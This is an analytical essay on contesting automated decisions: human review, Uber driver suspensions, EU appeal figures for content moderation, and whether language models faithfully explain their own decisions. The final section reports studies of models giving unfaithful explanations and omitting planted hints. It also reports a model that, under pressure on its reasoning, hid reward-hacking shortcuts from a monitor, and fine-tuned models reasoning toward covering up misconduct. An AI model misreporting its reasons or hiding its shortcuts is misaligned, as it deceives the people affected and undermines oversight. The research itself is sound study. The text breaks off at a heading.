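The European guidelines require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. She also needs time, the trips behind the driver's fraud score, a rough idea of how the software calculated it, and the driver's own account. If she sees only the score, she can do little except agree with it.

A competent reviewer knows what the software measures and where it tends to go wrong. People who lack this knowledge often defer to the software and ignore evidence against it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Biber notes that the draft AI Act required people who oversee high-risk systems to be aware of this bias. Awareness won't help much, though, if the reviewer can't check the score.

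Time is the easiest of these to cut. An employee who handles 200 alerts in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, enough to read a summary but not to call anyone. California's new rules on automated decisions count a person as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, considers it with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. They set no minimum time, so a company could train its reviewers well and then give them too many cases.

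Even an employee with the authority to lift suspensions will probably confirm too many if she has to write a justification for each one she lifts but can confirm the rest with a click.

Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises a comment on Colorado's draft rules by Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student. Thornhill wants organisations to record what a reviewer actually considered, and to do so when the review happens. With such records, Uber could have shown the Amsterdam court what, if anything, its employees did. Thornhill also wants people to get the specific reason for a decision. A rejected job applicant can do little if he is told only that the employer considered "employment information". If he learns that the employer counted four months of relevant experience and required twelve, he can dispute the record or how the employer applied the requirement.

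### One suspended driver, three designs

Suppose a company's software flags any driver who makes five or more trips in a week that are at least 40% longer than the recommended route. One driver has made seven. On two of them, his phone lost its signal in a tunnel and the app recorded a zigzag he never drove. On three others, passengers asked him to drop off a friend on the way, and on the remaining two he got lost.

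If the software acts alone, the driver loses access at once and gets a message about suspicious activity. The program can correct only the kinds of mistake its developers foresaw, for example by ignoring a recording in which a car crosses a river where there is no bridge. It has no input for what the passengers asked him to do. If the suspension ends automatically after a week, he can work again, but nobody has found out that it was a mistake.

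If an employee has to confirm the suspension, she wrongly confirms it whether or not she opens the maps. The summary screen shows seven long trips and a limit of five, which is enough for a suspension. If she opens the maps, she notices the two zigzags and discounts those trips, but the remaining five are still enough.

If an employee hears the driver before deciding whether to suspend him, she tells him which seven trips look suspicious and asks what happened. He explains about the passengers' friends. She writes to the three passengers, and two of them reply that he is telling the truth. Without those two trips and the two zigzags, only three suspicious trips are left, so she doesn't suspend him. She didn't have to take his word for it, which is important because dishonest drivers have explanations too.

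She still can't change the 40% rule. She also couldn't tell whether a driver's low ratings came from passengers who dislike foreign accents. Only an audit of many drivers might reveal that.

Hearing a driver before blocking him also lets him keep working in the meantime. This seems fine if he is suspected of taking detours, because the company can refund passengers a few euros if he turns out to be cheating. If a passenger has accused him of assault, the company should block him at once and hear him within a day or so. The U.S. Supreme Court faced a similar trade-off over welfare payments, but waiting to stop those payments could only cost money.

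### A ban or a right to challenge

Some governments let software make significant decisions alone and rely on people to challenge the mistakes. In the United Kingdom, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026, according to Rijo's guide to automated decisions. Organisations may now generally automate such decisions unless they use sensitive data, but they must tell people about the decisions, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention.

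California's rules apply from 1 January 2027. Before a business replaces human judgement with software in important decisions, including suspending or dismissing workers, it must tell the people affected and generally let them opt out. A business need not offer the opt-out if it provides an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Most businesses will probably choose the appeal, because a separate manual process for everyone who opts out would be expensive. Drivers are therefore unlikely to get the opt-out, which would let them refuse before any harm is done.

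Colorado published interim draft rules for its Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Act on 6 October 2026. Thornhill's comment discusses how the rules should handle disclosure, correction and reconsideration, and separates what the Act already requires from what Thornhill would like to add. Through such rules, officials can spell out what a proper review involves before disputes arise, whereas drivers in Amsterdam had to wait for an appeal court to do so.

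The best argument for a ban is that an automated suspension harms people immediately, including those who never complain. A ban also lets a regulator act against the whole practice. Australians who won Robodebt cases at the tribunal cancelled only their own debts, whereas the Dutch authority's decision covers how Uber treated drivers in general. But enforcement was slow, with the fine coming about six years after the complaint.

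The best argument for automating decisions and hearing challenges afterwards is that reviewers can concentrate on the cases people dispute. Suppose software flags 200 drivers a day, 20 of them wrongly, and one reviewer has eight hours. If she checks every driver before the suspension takes effect, she has 2.4 minutes for each and might catch a quarter of the mistakes. If 20 drivers object and she reviews only those, she has 24 minutes for each and might correct 80% of the mistakes among them.

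| What the reviewer does | Time per driver | Wrongly flagged drivers who object | Mistakes corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks all 200 before suspension | 2.4 minutes | Not needed | 5 of 20 |
| Reviews 20 objections afterwards | 24 minutes | 10 | 8 of 20 |
| Reviews 20 objections afterwards | 24 minutes | 5 | 4 of 20 |

With these invented figures, later challenges correct more mistakes than checking first if at least seven of the 20 wrongly flagged drivers object. That many may well object, because drivers notice as soon as they can't work, whereas job applicants whom software has filtered out may never suspect a mistake. The table leaves out the income that drivers lose while they wait, which is a reason to check first even if the check catches somewhat fewer mistakes.

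A ban on solely automated decisions also gives companies a reason to add a reviewer who does nothing useful. If the law had allowed the automation, Uber would have had less reason to present its Kraków team as the real decision-maker. British law weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it, since the new safeguards apply only if no person was meaningfully involved.

### The proposal to amend Article 22

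In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving Article 22 some way towards the British approach. The proposal would replace the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. Rijo describes this as an attempt to stop the article from being read as a prohibition. The rewording may matter less than it seems, because "allowed only if" and "banned unless" have the same effect when the conditions are the same.

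The change to the contract exception is more important. Under the proposal, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The best argument for this is that the exception almost never applies under the present test, since a person could in principle make nearly any decision that software makes. A bank that offers loans within minutes, for example, can't be sure that its automation counts as necessary.

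But the amendment would also help a company that suspends drivers automatically. The company could argue that quick suspensions are necessary to carry out its contracts, and it would no longer matter that an employee could have checked 126 cases in 16 days. Drivers would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, but often they could use them only after their income had stopped.

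The existing wording still applied in October 2026. A narrower amendment could cover only decisions on new applications, where a human check delays everyone. This would give the bank its certainty while keeping the stricter test for decisions that take away someone's existing income.

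## Appeals against content moderation decisions

Large social media platforms remove so much content that they rely heavily on software and leave it to users to object to mistakes. European Union law now entitles those users to be told why their content was removed, to complain, and to take the dispute to an outside body. Platforms must also publish the outcomes of these complaints, so there are far more figures than for decisions about loans or welfare payments, although they are easy to misread.

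### Reasons, a complaint and an outside body

Suppose a nurse posts a photograph that shows women how to check their breasts for lumps, and a platform's software removes it as nudity. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), the platform must send her a statement of reasons. In it, the platform must identify the rule she supposedly broke, give the facts it relied on and explain why the post breaks the rule. It must also disclose whether software found the post or made the decision.

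She then has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. If her complaint shows that the post broke no rule, the platform must restore it without undue delay. Either way, it must give her a reasoned decision. Article 20, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, requires platforms to make these decisions under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means".

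So software may remove the photograph on its own, and a person has to be involved only if the nurse complains. The Act entitles her to a reply, whereas the GDPR at best implies a duty to reply to objections. But she gets only one complaint and one reply, which falls short of a dialogue. If the platform just repeats that it bans nudity and ignores her point about medical images, the Act doesn't clearly entitle her to a second reply. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III* also includes a duty to offer users a means of contact that doesn't rely solely on automated tools, but the employee who answers need not have any power over the post.

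Her next option is an outside dispute body that a national regulator has certified. The platform pays the body's fees if she wins, and she normally doesn't have to cover the platform's costs if she loses. The body's ruling isn't binding, but the platform must deal with the body in good faith.

### Fifty million reversals

In February 2026 the European Commission announced that users had appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own procedures since the Act took effect. The platforms reversed 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog post by Maynard that adds up the platforms' reports, gives a higher rate for the second half of 2025. In those six months, the very large platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints and fully or partly reversed 17.7 million decisions, or 39.1%. The platforms compile these figures themselves.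 TikTok, Meta and Google account for most of the total, so a change at one company could move the overall rate.

People could review the complaints despite their number. At two minutes each, 45.3 million complaints would take about 1.5 million hours, or six months' work for roughly 1,600 full-time staff. At ten minutes each, they would take nearly 8,000 staff. Companies of this size can afford that, so the volume of complaints is a poor excuse for the kind of token human involvement that the Amsterdam court criticised at Uber.

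The Commission also reported that platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms, not in response to reports of illegal content. So the platform usually writes the rule, applies it and hears the complaint. The nurse may persuade it that her photograph falls under an exception for medical images. If there is no such exception, she has to argue that there should be one, and the complaint procedure isn't designed for that.

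Outside bodies often disagree with the platforms. According to the Commission, these bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the same half-year and overturned 52% of the decisions in the cases they closed. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, received nearly 10,000 complaints between November 2024 and August 2025. About a third fell within its remit, and it ruled on more than 1,500, siding with the user in over three-quarters of them, Courthouse News reports. When it could see the posts, it overturned 65% of Facebook's decisions.

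The overall rate may be higher partly because platforms sometimes don't defend themselves. The centre complained that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok were often slow to cooperate and that YouTube was worse, Dawn reports. YouTube replied that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to receive users' data, according to The Sun.

Few people take their disputes to these outside bodies. DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* counted tens of thousands of eligible disputes and decisions across five of them. Even 50,000 would be only one for every 3,300 complaints in the Commission's total. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the bodies, has called them Europe's best-kept secret.

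The Commission presents the 50 million reversals as a success for users, but Szczepanski (2026), in *DSA*, concludes from the same data that the Act has made automatic moderation stricter. The two views are compatible, because a platform that starts removing twice as many harmless posts and still restores a third of them will report twice as many reversals, even though the number of harmless posts that stay down has also doubled.

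### Why the reversal rate is not an error rate

A hypothetical platform removes 1,000,000 posts in a month. Users appeal 10,000 of the removals (1%), and the platform reverses 3,000 of those (30%). As with the reversals in *Mathews*, the 30% covers only the cases that people pursued. Nobody has rechecked the other 990,000 removals, so the reversal rate is consistent with almost any number of mistakes among them. The table's figures are based on the assumption that the platform decides every appeal correctly.

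| Wrong removals among the 990,000 without an appeal | Wrong removals in total | Error rate for all removals | Share of wrong removals that appeals corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0.3% | 100% |
| 2% | 22,800 | 2.3% | 13% |
| 10% | 102,000 | 10.2% | 2.9% |
| 30% | 300,000 | 30% | 1% |

Appeals work perfectly in the first row and barely matter in the last. heise online's *50 million times right* says the Commission's figures show that a significant portion of the content platforms' systems flagged turns out to be legitimate on closer inspection. That is true of the posts people appealed, but it may or may not be true of the rest.

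The platform could estimate what share of the 990,000 removals were wrong by having careful reviewers check 1,000 of them, chosen at random. If 20 were wrong, the best estimate would be 2%, and the true share would probably lie between about 1.2% and 3.1%. At ten minutes a post, the check would take one person about a month. The Act already requires platforms to publish indicators of their automated moderation's accuracy, but a platform that measures itself can choose a method that makes it look accurate, so an outside auditor should draw the sample.

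The reversal rate also does not show that the platform decides appeals well, because a reviewer who reversed 30% of decisions at random would have the same rate. To rule this out, an auditor could add 100 clearly wrong removals and 100 clearly right ones to the queue. A competent reviewer would reverse most of the wrong removals and hardly any of the right ones, while someone choosing at random would reverse about 30 of each.

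### Who appeals and who gives up

According to *User Appeals*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), people who appeal usually believe they broke no rule and care enough to contest the decision. Deliberate rule-breakers seldom appeal. If this is right, mistakes are more common among appealed removals than among other removals, and the last row of the table is too pessimistic.

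But people also fail to appeal for reasons unrelated to the merits of their case. *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* describes the barriers that activists, sex workers, sex educators and LGBTQIA+ users met when they tried to recover posts and accounts through automated appeals. If such groups face more wrongful removals and also find it harder to appeal, the figures will understate the errors that affect them.

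A field experiment on Reddit tested what happens when appealing takes more effort. Volunteers moderate each Reddit community and can ban members, who may then appeal. For four months, *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) randomly assigned banned users of a community with over 29 million members to one of two procedures. One group messaged the moderators, as usual. The other first had to answer questions about their past behaviour and the community's rules, and the moderators saw an appeal only once the user had finished answering.

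About 70% of the second group gave up. The moderators still granted roughly as many appeals as in the first group, and they were spared 91% of the abusive ones. This suggests that the extra work mostly discouraged people whose appeals would have failed anyway, which helps volunteer moderators with little time.

However, equal totals don't prove that the same kinds of people won. The questions may have discouraged some users with good cases while helping others to present theirs better. A granted appeal also isn't necessarily a corrected mistake. The moderators wanted to know whether the banned user had reflected on their behaviour and understood the rules, which is closer to deciding on parole than to hearing an appeal. A user who did nothing wrong has nothing to reflect on, and may do worse than one who apologises convincingly.

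How much effort to demand also depends on what the person stands to lose. The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review* argues that permanent bans call for the most careful procedure that is practical. Ideally, a human would have to review any permanent ban on an established account, and appeals would have a deadline. That seems sensible because the nurse can post another photograph but may not be able to rebuild an account with ten years of contacts.

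### Whether being heard makes a refusal easier to accept

Appeals might also help people who lose them. Tyler holds that people accept decisions more readily when they have had a voice. His view is part of research on procedural justice, the fairness of a procedure as distinct from its outcome. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018) notes that when humans decide, people who rate the procedure higher also tend to rate the outcome higher.

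A correlation like this could arise because a fair hearing helps people accept losing, or because people who win think well of the hearing. To tell which explanation is right, researchers have to keep the outcome the same and change only the hearing.

Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, tested several appeal formats in a large online experiment. Participants considered social media decisions that had gone against the user. Some could write an appeal in one of the formats, while a comparison group could not appeal. None of the formats improved participants' ratings of how fair, accountable and trustworthy the decision-making seemed, or of how much control they felt they had.

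Atreja and colleagues point out that the scenarios were hypothetical and that nothing participants wrote could change the unfavorable result. They also cite research showing that the outcome affects people's satisfaction with the process. The experiment therefore shows that an appeal with no prospect of success didn't make an imaginary removal seem fairer, but not that real appeals have no effect.

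Other experiments have found some effect. In *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024), 2,936 people tried forms for reporting other users' posts. Those who got a simple list of categories felt slightly more heard than those who got none. They scored about 0.15 points above the other group's average of 5.23, a difference that is statistically significant only on the more lenient, one-sided test. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) cites a more encouraging study of an algorithm that divided up goods. Letting people contest the algorithm's decisions made it seem fairer, because they came to see that any division had limitations.

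A written appeal may also fail to offer what people want, because reviewing one post again can't settle broader objections to moderation. The participants in the 2020 experiment disputed the particular removal, but they also objected to the inconsistency of the system, to automation and to the aim of moderating content at all.

For *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues at Google and the polling company Ipsos held five three-hour workshops with a total of 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The participants discussed hypothetical AI systems for stroke diagnosis, job applicant screening, credit scoring and law enforcement, which typically traded accuracy against explanations, appeals or oversight. They thought AI was good at mechanical tasks but largely incapable of morally complex judgement.

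The researchers introduced the term "negotiability" for the ability to go beyond the formal criteria and work flexibly around the system, which participants valued. The nurse can learn from an explanation which rule her photograph broke, but negotiability means that somebody could decide the rule shouldn't apply to it. If people want negotiability, it makes sense that a comment box didn't satisfy them in the 2020 experiment. We can't tell from the workshops how common this wish is, because the 60 participants were discussing situations that most of them had not met. Negotiability also has a drawback, since a moderator who can make an exception for the nurse can also make one for anyone who pleads well.

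In a survey experiment by Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), American Facebook users saw moderation decisions with varying descriptions of who had made them. They considered panels of experts more legitimate than either algorithms or juries of ordinary users, so they didn't simply prefer human decision-makers. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two surveys of 200 people each about bail decisions, in which respondents expected both AI and human decision-makers to justify their decisions.

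### Whether an empty hearing pays

If being heard makes people accept a bad outcome, a company has a reason to hear their appeals and change nothing. This is a serious objection because psychologists studying the effect and companies exploiting it would both measure success by how satisfied people are. Suppose 1,000 people appeal and 300 of them are right. If 70% of the people are satisfied whether the company restores those 300 posts or none, nobody could learn from a satisfaction survey whether the company had corrected its mistakes.

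The evidence suggests that this is harder to do than it sounds. In the 2020 experiment, a hearing that could change nothing produced no goodwill, and the reporting form produced very little. According to Atreja and colleagues, some users describe appealing to a platform as "speaking into a void", so they evidently notice when nobody is listening.

But a conversation might be more effective than a form. For *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) recruited 24 people through a job agency and an apartment complex with many retirees. Each participant learned about either a program that predicts job seekers' prospects or a health wristband for older people, and had to decide whether it should be adopted. Participants could question a researcher about it in two 15-minute sessions.

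The answers made the participants more confident in their decisions, but some had trouble judging how well they understood the system, and some tried to leave understanding it to others. The researchers also mention two earlier studies of interactive explanations. One found that they improved laypeople's comprehension, and the other found the opposite. None of these people were contesting a decision about themselves. Still, if half an hour of answers can raise people's confidence faster than their understanding, a company could use the same method on people it has wronged.

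An empty hearing can also be useful to the institution that holds it without persuading anybody, because it takes up time and can keep a dispute out of court. When Arkansas used an algorithm to allocate home care, nearly half of the recipients lost a substantial number of hours. Some of them sued, and the state argued that they first had to exhaust its own complaint procedures. The state's supreme court rejected this argument, according to Pi and colleagues, who include the case among their 43. If the court had accepted it, the procedures would have protected the state even if every recipient thought they were a sham.

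The best protection against empty hearings is to judge them by the errors they correct. The planted cases described above would immediately expose a procedure that did not correct errors, even if it was polite.

### What happens when people press harder

A platform can also hear appeals honestly and correct individual cases without fixing the cause of the errors. Facebook once required people to use their real names, and its software kept suspending Native Americans with surnames such as Lone Hill and Brown Eyes. Vaccaro and colleagues write in the 2021 paper that many appealed. Lance Brown Eyes got his name back, but the software went on suspending others until the community took the story to the press. As with the Robodebt tribunal, successful appeals didn't change the rule.

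Officials in Arkansas made exceptions for individual plaintiffs but resisted both an audit and any change to the algorithm. Pi and colleagues call this kind of response a strategic concession. The officials defended the algorithm as "much more objective" than human assessors and pointed to recipients whose hours had gone up. The state abandoned the algorithm only after lawsuits and a public outcry.

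Other operators tried to avoid answering at all. Air Canada said the chatbot that had misled a customer was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. An executive of the American eating disorders charity NEDA accused a user of inventing her complaint about its chatbot, and the charity acknowledged the problem only when evidence and publicity mounted. Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, argued that discrimination law didn't cover it because its clients made the hiring decisions. A court rejected this argument, and the case remains unresolved.

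Some challenges succeeded quickly. In 2020 British students forced the government to withdraw an algorithm that had assigned their A-level grades, and Stanford University dropped one that had put its junior doctors near the back of the queue for Covid vaccines. Pi and colleagues attribute these quick successes to harm that was plain and easy to trace to one institution, which had an alternative it could easily adopt. Publicity then added pressure. But even well-organised protest achieved little when the demand threatened a core interest of the operator, as with Google's contract to supply the Israeli government.

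These explanations are plausible, but the researchers identified the causes after they knew how each case ended, and factors that seem decisive in hindsight may not predict much. Their advice to argue about procedural rights and avoid being drawn into a technical debate is based mainly on two American cases. In one, teachers in Houston challenged a secret formula for rating their work and reached a favourable settlement.

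In the other case, Idaho used a formula to set budgets for disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, and refused to reveal it because it was a trade secret. The recipients stopped disputing the formula and argued instead that they had been given no meaningful opportunity to contest the cuts to their budgets. That argument succeeded, and in 2017 the state agreed in a settlement to replace the system. The state still had not finished doing so in 2026, fourteen years after the dispute began.

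## Language models explaining their own decisions

Idaho kept its budget formula secret, but a court could have ordered the state to produce it. An agency that used a large language model to decide benefits claims would have no such formula. The model calculates its output from billions of numbers, and nobody can find the reason for a decision just by reading them. A claimant could still ask the model why it refused her and get a fluent answer within seconds. This answer would be a self-explanation, a language model's own statement of why it gave an output. It explains the refusal only if it is faithful, meaning that it matches what produced the decision.

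### Why a stated reason can be wrong

A language model writes text piece by piece, each time calculating what is likely to come next. If it is given a claim, outputs "refused", and then has to explain the refusal, it continues with a reason that fits both the claim and the word "refused". Usually several reasons fit. If the claimant missed an appointment, "you missed an appointment" is a plausible continuation whether or not the missed appointment affected the decision. The model can draw on some of its earlier internal calculations for the explanation, but nothing guarantees that it will report them correctly.

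Language models can also justify decisions they never made. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) asked five models to explain decisions already given in the prompt, such as a rejected loan application, and then to justify the opposite decision on the same facts. Veldanda mentions only four missing answers out of 400, all due to technical errors.

It may help if the model gives its reasons before its answer. Reasoning models do this at length, in what is called a chain of thought, and the answer can then depend on the reasoning. But the chain of thought can still leave out other influences on the answer.

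### Planting a cue

Researchers can't look up a model's true reasons, so they set up cases in which they know one of them. They take a question and add a cue that should be irrelevant to the answer. If the answer changes, the cue affected it, and a faithful explanation should mention the cue.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues used this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one test, they arranged the sample questions in the prompt so that the correct answer was always option A. In another, they used questions that invite stereotyped answers. According to Veldanda's summary, the models' explanations often defended stereotyped answers without mentioning the feature that had triggered the stereotype.

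Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) looked for the same problem in chains of thought. The researchers added hints about the answer to the questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned using the hint only one time in four on average, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026).

The three-quarters figure covers only the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, not all of its explanations. Suppose researchers ask 1,000 questions with hints, the model switches to the hinted answer on 200, and its reasoning mentions the hint in 50 of those. The reasoning then omits a known cause in 150 cases, or 15% of the total. The test doesn't show whether the stated reasons were right for the other 800 questions.

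The cue can be as small as one word. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a model judging the sentence "Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report". The researchers insert "secretly" before "stayed". If the model's decision changes, its explanation should mention the secrecy, and if the decision stays the same, the explanation shouldn't. The second requirement prevents a model from passing the test by mentioning everything. It is a little too strict, though, because the secrecy might have influenced the model without changing its decision.

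Planted hints have become less useful for testing models' explanations as models have improved, because good models mostly ignore them. If a hint changes two answers in 1,000, researchers have only two explanations to examine. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this the vanishing signal problem in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company acknowledged that it lacked "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". A model that ignores planted hints may still misreport how it used the ordinary facts in a benefits claim.

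### Predicting the model's next decision

Mayne and colleagues test whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. For example, if the explanation for refusing a claim is that the claimant's savings are too high, the observer should expect the model to approve an otherwise identical claim from someone with much lower savings.

The researchers used seven datasets on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, employees who quit, incomes, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about traffic accidents. They turned each record into a short description with a question that had two possible answers. Eighteen models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, answered the questions and explained their answers. The researchers paired each case with a similar one, usually a real record differing in at most two characteristics, for a total of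 7,000 pairs.

Five language models then served as predictors. Each predictor saw the first case and the answer to it, and guessed how the original model would answer the second case. It made one guess without the explanation and one with it. If A₀ is the share of correct guesses without the explanation and A₁ is the share with it, the score is:

normalized simulatability gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

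Suppose explanations raise the predictors' accuracy from 70% to 79%. Out of 100 guesses, the number of errors falls from 30 to 21. The explanations have removed 9 of the 30 errors, so the gain is 30%. A rise from 90% to 99% is also nine points, but it removes 90% of the errors, so the gain is 90%. A negative gain means the explanations made the guesses worse.

For each of the 18 models, the explanations removed between 11.0% and 36.5% of the predictors' errors. For GPT-5.2, they removed 34.7%, raising the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%. The smallest models did worst, but beyond a modest size, bigger models weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.5's explanations removed 28.4% of errors, less than the 33.8% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5.

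This is good evidence that self-explanations are informative, but even the best ones left almost two-thirds of the errors. Randomness accounts for part of this, because a model may answer the same question differently on another occasion. For one Qwen model, perfect explanations could have removed only an estimated 77.8% of the errors, and its actual explanations removed 35.6%.

To check whether any sensible explanation would have helped the predictors as much, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The researchers conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

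Models probably do explain their own decisions better than other models can, but the advantage is small. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations removed 35.9% of the errors, compared with 31.7% for explanations from other models. Across the families, explanations from another model provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. A refused claimant could therefore learn nearly as much by asking a different chatbot to guess the reason for the decision.

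All the predictors were language models, so it is also unclear how much a human reader would learn from the explanations. Reading them cut errors by just under a quarter for the two most accurate predictors and by about a third for the others. A welfare lawyer who already knows how the agency's model tends to decide might gain less than a claimant who has never seen one of its decisions.

The explanations also failed badly in some cases, which the averages don't show. They removed 42.8% of errors on the diabetes data but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. In 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on and kill four men or making it swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking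 active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved and killed the men.

Anyone who believed the explanation would have thought that the sexes didn't matter, and someone who suspects discrimination needs to know whether they did. But this example may not be typical. In the income data, misleading explanations were no more common when the two cases differed in sex, race or age, and were more common when they differed in education or occupation. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble describing complicated judgements and weren't covering up prejudice.

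### Reasons for doubt

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how it reached that answer. The comparison with outsiders' explanations is evidence against a complete lack of access, but the models' advantage of a few points suggests that their access is slight.

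They also argue that asking a model to explain a decision can change the decision. An agency might test its model without explanations, find it accurate, and then turn on explanations for the public. People would then receive decisions from a process the agency never tested. Finally, models tend to agree with the people they talk to and sometimes make up facts, so they can produce a coherent defence of a wrong answer.

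Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude that people should treat a self-explanation as an argument to check, not as a report of what happened inside the model. This could work quite well for a claimant, who can check "you missed an appointment on 4 May" against her diary, whatever really caused the refusal. If the statement is false, or if the rules don't allow a refusal for one missed appointment, the reason doesn't justify the refusal, and the agency must find a better reason or pay.

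But the approach can't expose a pretext that is true. Suppose a model refuses claimants who missed an appointment only if they have foreign names. The missed appointment cited in each refusal letter is real, and the rules may well permit refusal on that ground, so a claimant who checks the argument will find nothing wrong with it. To find the discrimination, someone would have to know what made the model apply the rule to her and not to others.

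### How operators and developers shape the reasons

A model's reasons also depend on its training and its operator's instructions. Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, studied both influences in three small models that anyone can download. They started with a collection of everyday rules about fairness and cheating, taken from online communities such as Reddit, and had another model reverse them into self-interested ones. They then fine-tuned each model (trained it further on a small set of examples) with either the original rules or the reversed ones.

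In one dilemma, a model had to decide whether to reveal that executives had interfered in the company's affairs to favour someone. The original LLaMA model chose to reveal it, citing transparency. The version trained on reversed rules chose to report that the investigation had found no issues, to avoid "reputational damage". Human readers classed 85% of that version's reasons as self-interested. For a Qwen model with the same training, about 70% of the reasons were still moral. The percentages are rough because the readers judged only 20 responses from each LLaMA version under each set of instructions, so 85% is 17 responses.

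Instructions could override the training. Operators usually give a model a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the user doesn't see. When the prompt favoured honesty and fairness, all of the sampled reasons from every version of LLaMA appealed to moral principles. When the prompt favoured the opposite, 85% of the original model's reasons were self-interested.

Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure faithfulness. The selfish reasons accompanied selfish choices, so they may have been accurate. The researchers worry that a consistent argument for a harmful decision is harder to contest than a muddled one. An agency could also instruct its model to cite the benefit rules in every refusal, and the letters would then cite the rules whether or not the rules were the reason for the refusal. A claimant's adviser should therefore ask to see the system prompt as well as the explanation.

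Developers can also teach a model to leave things out. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* described a small training run in which a model sometimes took shortcuts, earning a high score without doing the task as intended. The training took into account the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions, which put direct pressure on that reasoning.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of online comments, quotes the results. During training, the model's use of words related to shortcuts fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training didn't take the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused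 the model in the first run to mention shortcuts less often. That run wasn't part of any model that Google released.

An agency could easily do the same by accident. Suppose its staff give a low rating to every explanation that mentions the claimant's neighbourhood. They hope the model will stop using the neighbourhood, but it can earn better ratings just by not mentioning it. Someone who inspects the chain of thought might not find the neighbourhood mentioned there either. In simple experiments, *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found that when researchers penalised a model for mentioning something in its output, it stopped mentioning it in its reasoning too.

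That would be a loss, because chains of thought can reveal a lot when nobody has trained the model to censor them. Naru News describes 2025 OpenAI research in which a monitor that saw only a model's actions caught 60% of the cases where the model cheated in a particular way, while one that also read its reasoning caught 95%. But there may be less reasoning to read in future. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers think OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text.

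### Whether everyone gets an equally good explanation

Two people who receive the same refusal might get explanations of different quality. Veldanda wrote 80 scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgements, and made two versions of each that differed only in a detail such as the person's name. Five models explained the decision in both versions, producing 400 pairs of explanations. Veldanda compared the explanations on eight measures, including length, tone and vocabulary, and found highly significant differences on all of them.

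This headline result is much weaker than it looks. The test used the absolute difference in length, so explanations of 100 and 110 words differ by 10 whichever person got the longer one. Two texts are almost never equal in length, so the average will be above zero even if the models treat all groups alike. A better test would also compare explanations for two names from the same group, to show how much they vary when the group doesn't change.

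Veldanda also reports more modest results on which group scored higher. Women got explanations averaging 17 words longer than men's, with more distinct reasons. People identified as Muslim got about one and a half fewer reasons than people identified as Christian. There were no significant differences by race or age. Only four of the 25 comparisons were significant, and about one would be expected to be significant by chance. The result for religion rests on eight scenarios, but it deserves follow-up because a claimant who gets two reasons instead of four has fewer statements to check and dispute. If the effect is real, it may also be hard to remove. When Veldanda told two of the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain decisions equally well to everyone, the differences in length and tone didn't shrink significantly.

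The models in this study hadn't made the decisions, so they had no decision process of their own to report. The same is true of a language model that writes the letters for a bank's scoring model. If it receives only the application and the result, it has to guess the reason, so it should at least be given the scoring model's calculation. Even then, somebody should check the letter against the calculation, because language models sometimes omit causes or invent them, as Herrewijnen and colleagues point out.

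### What follow-up questions add

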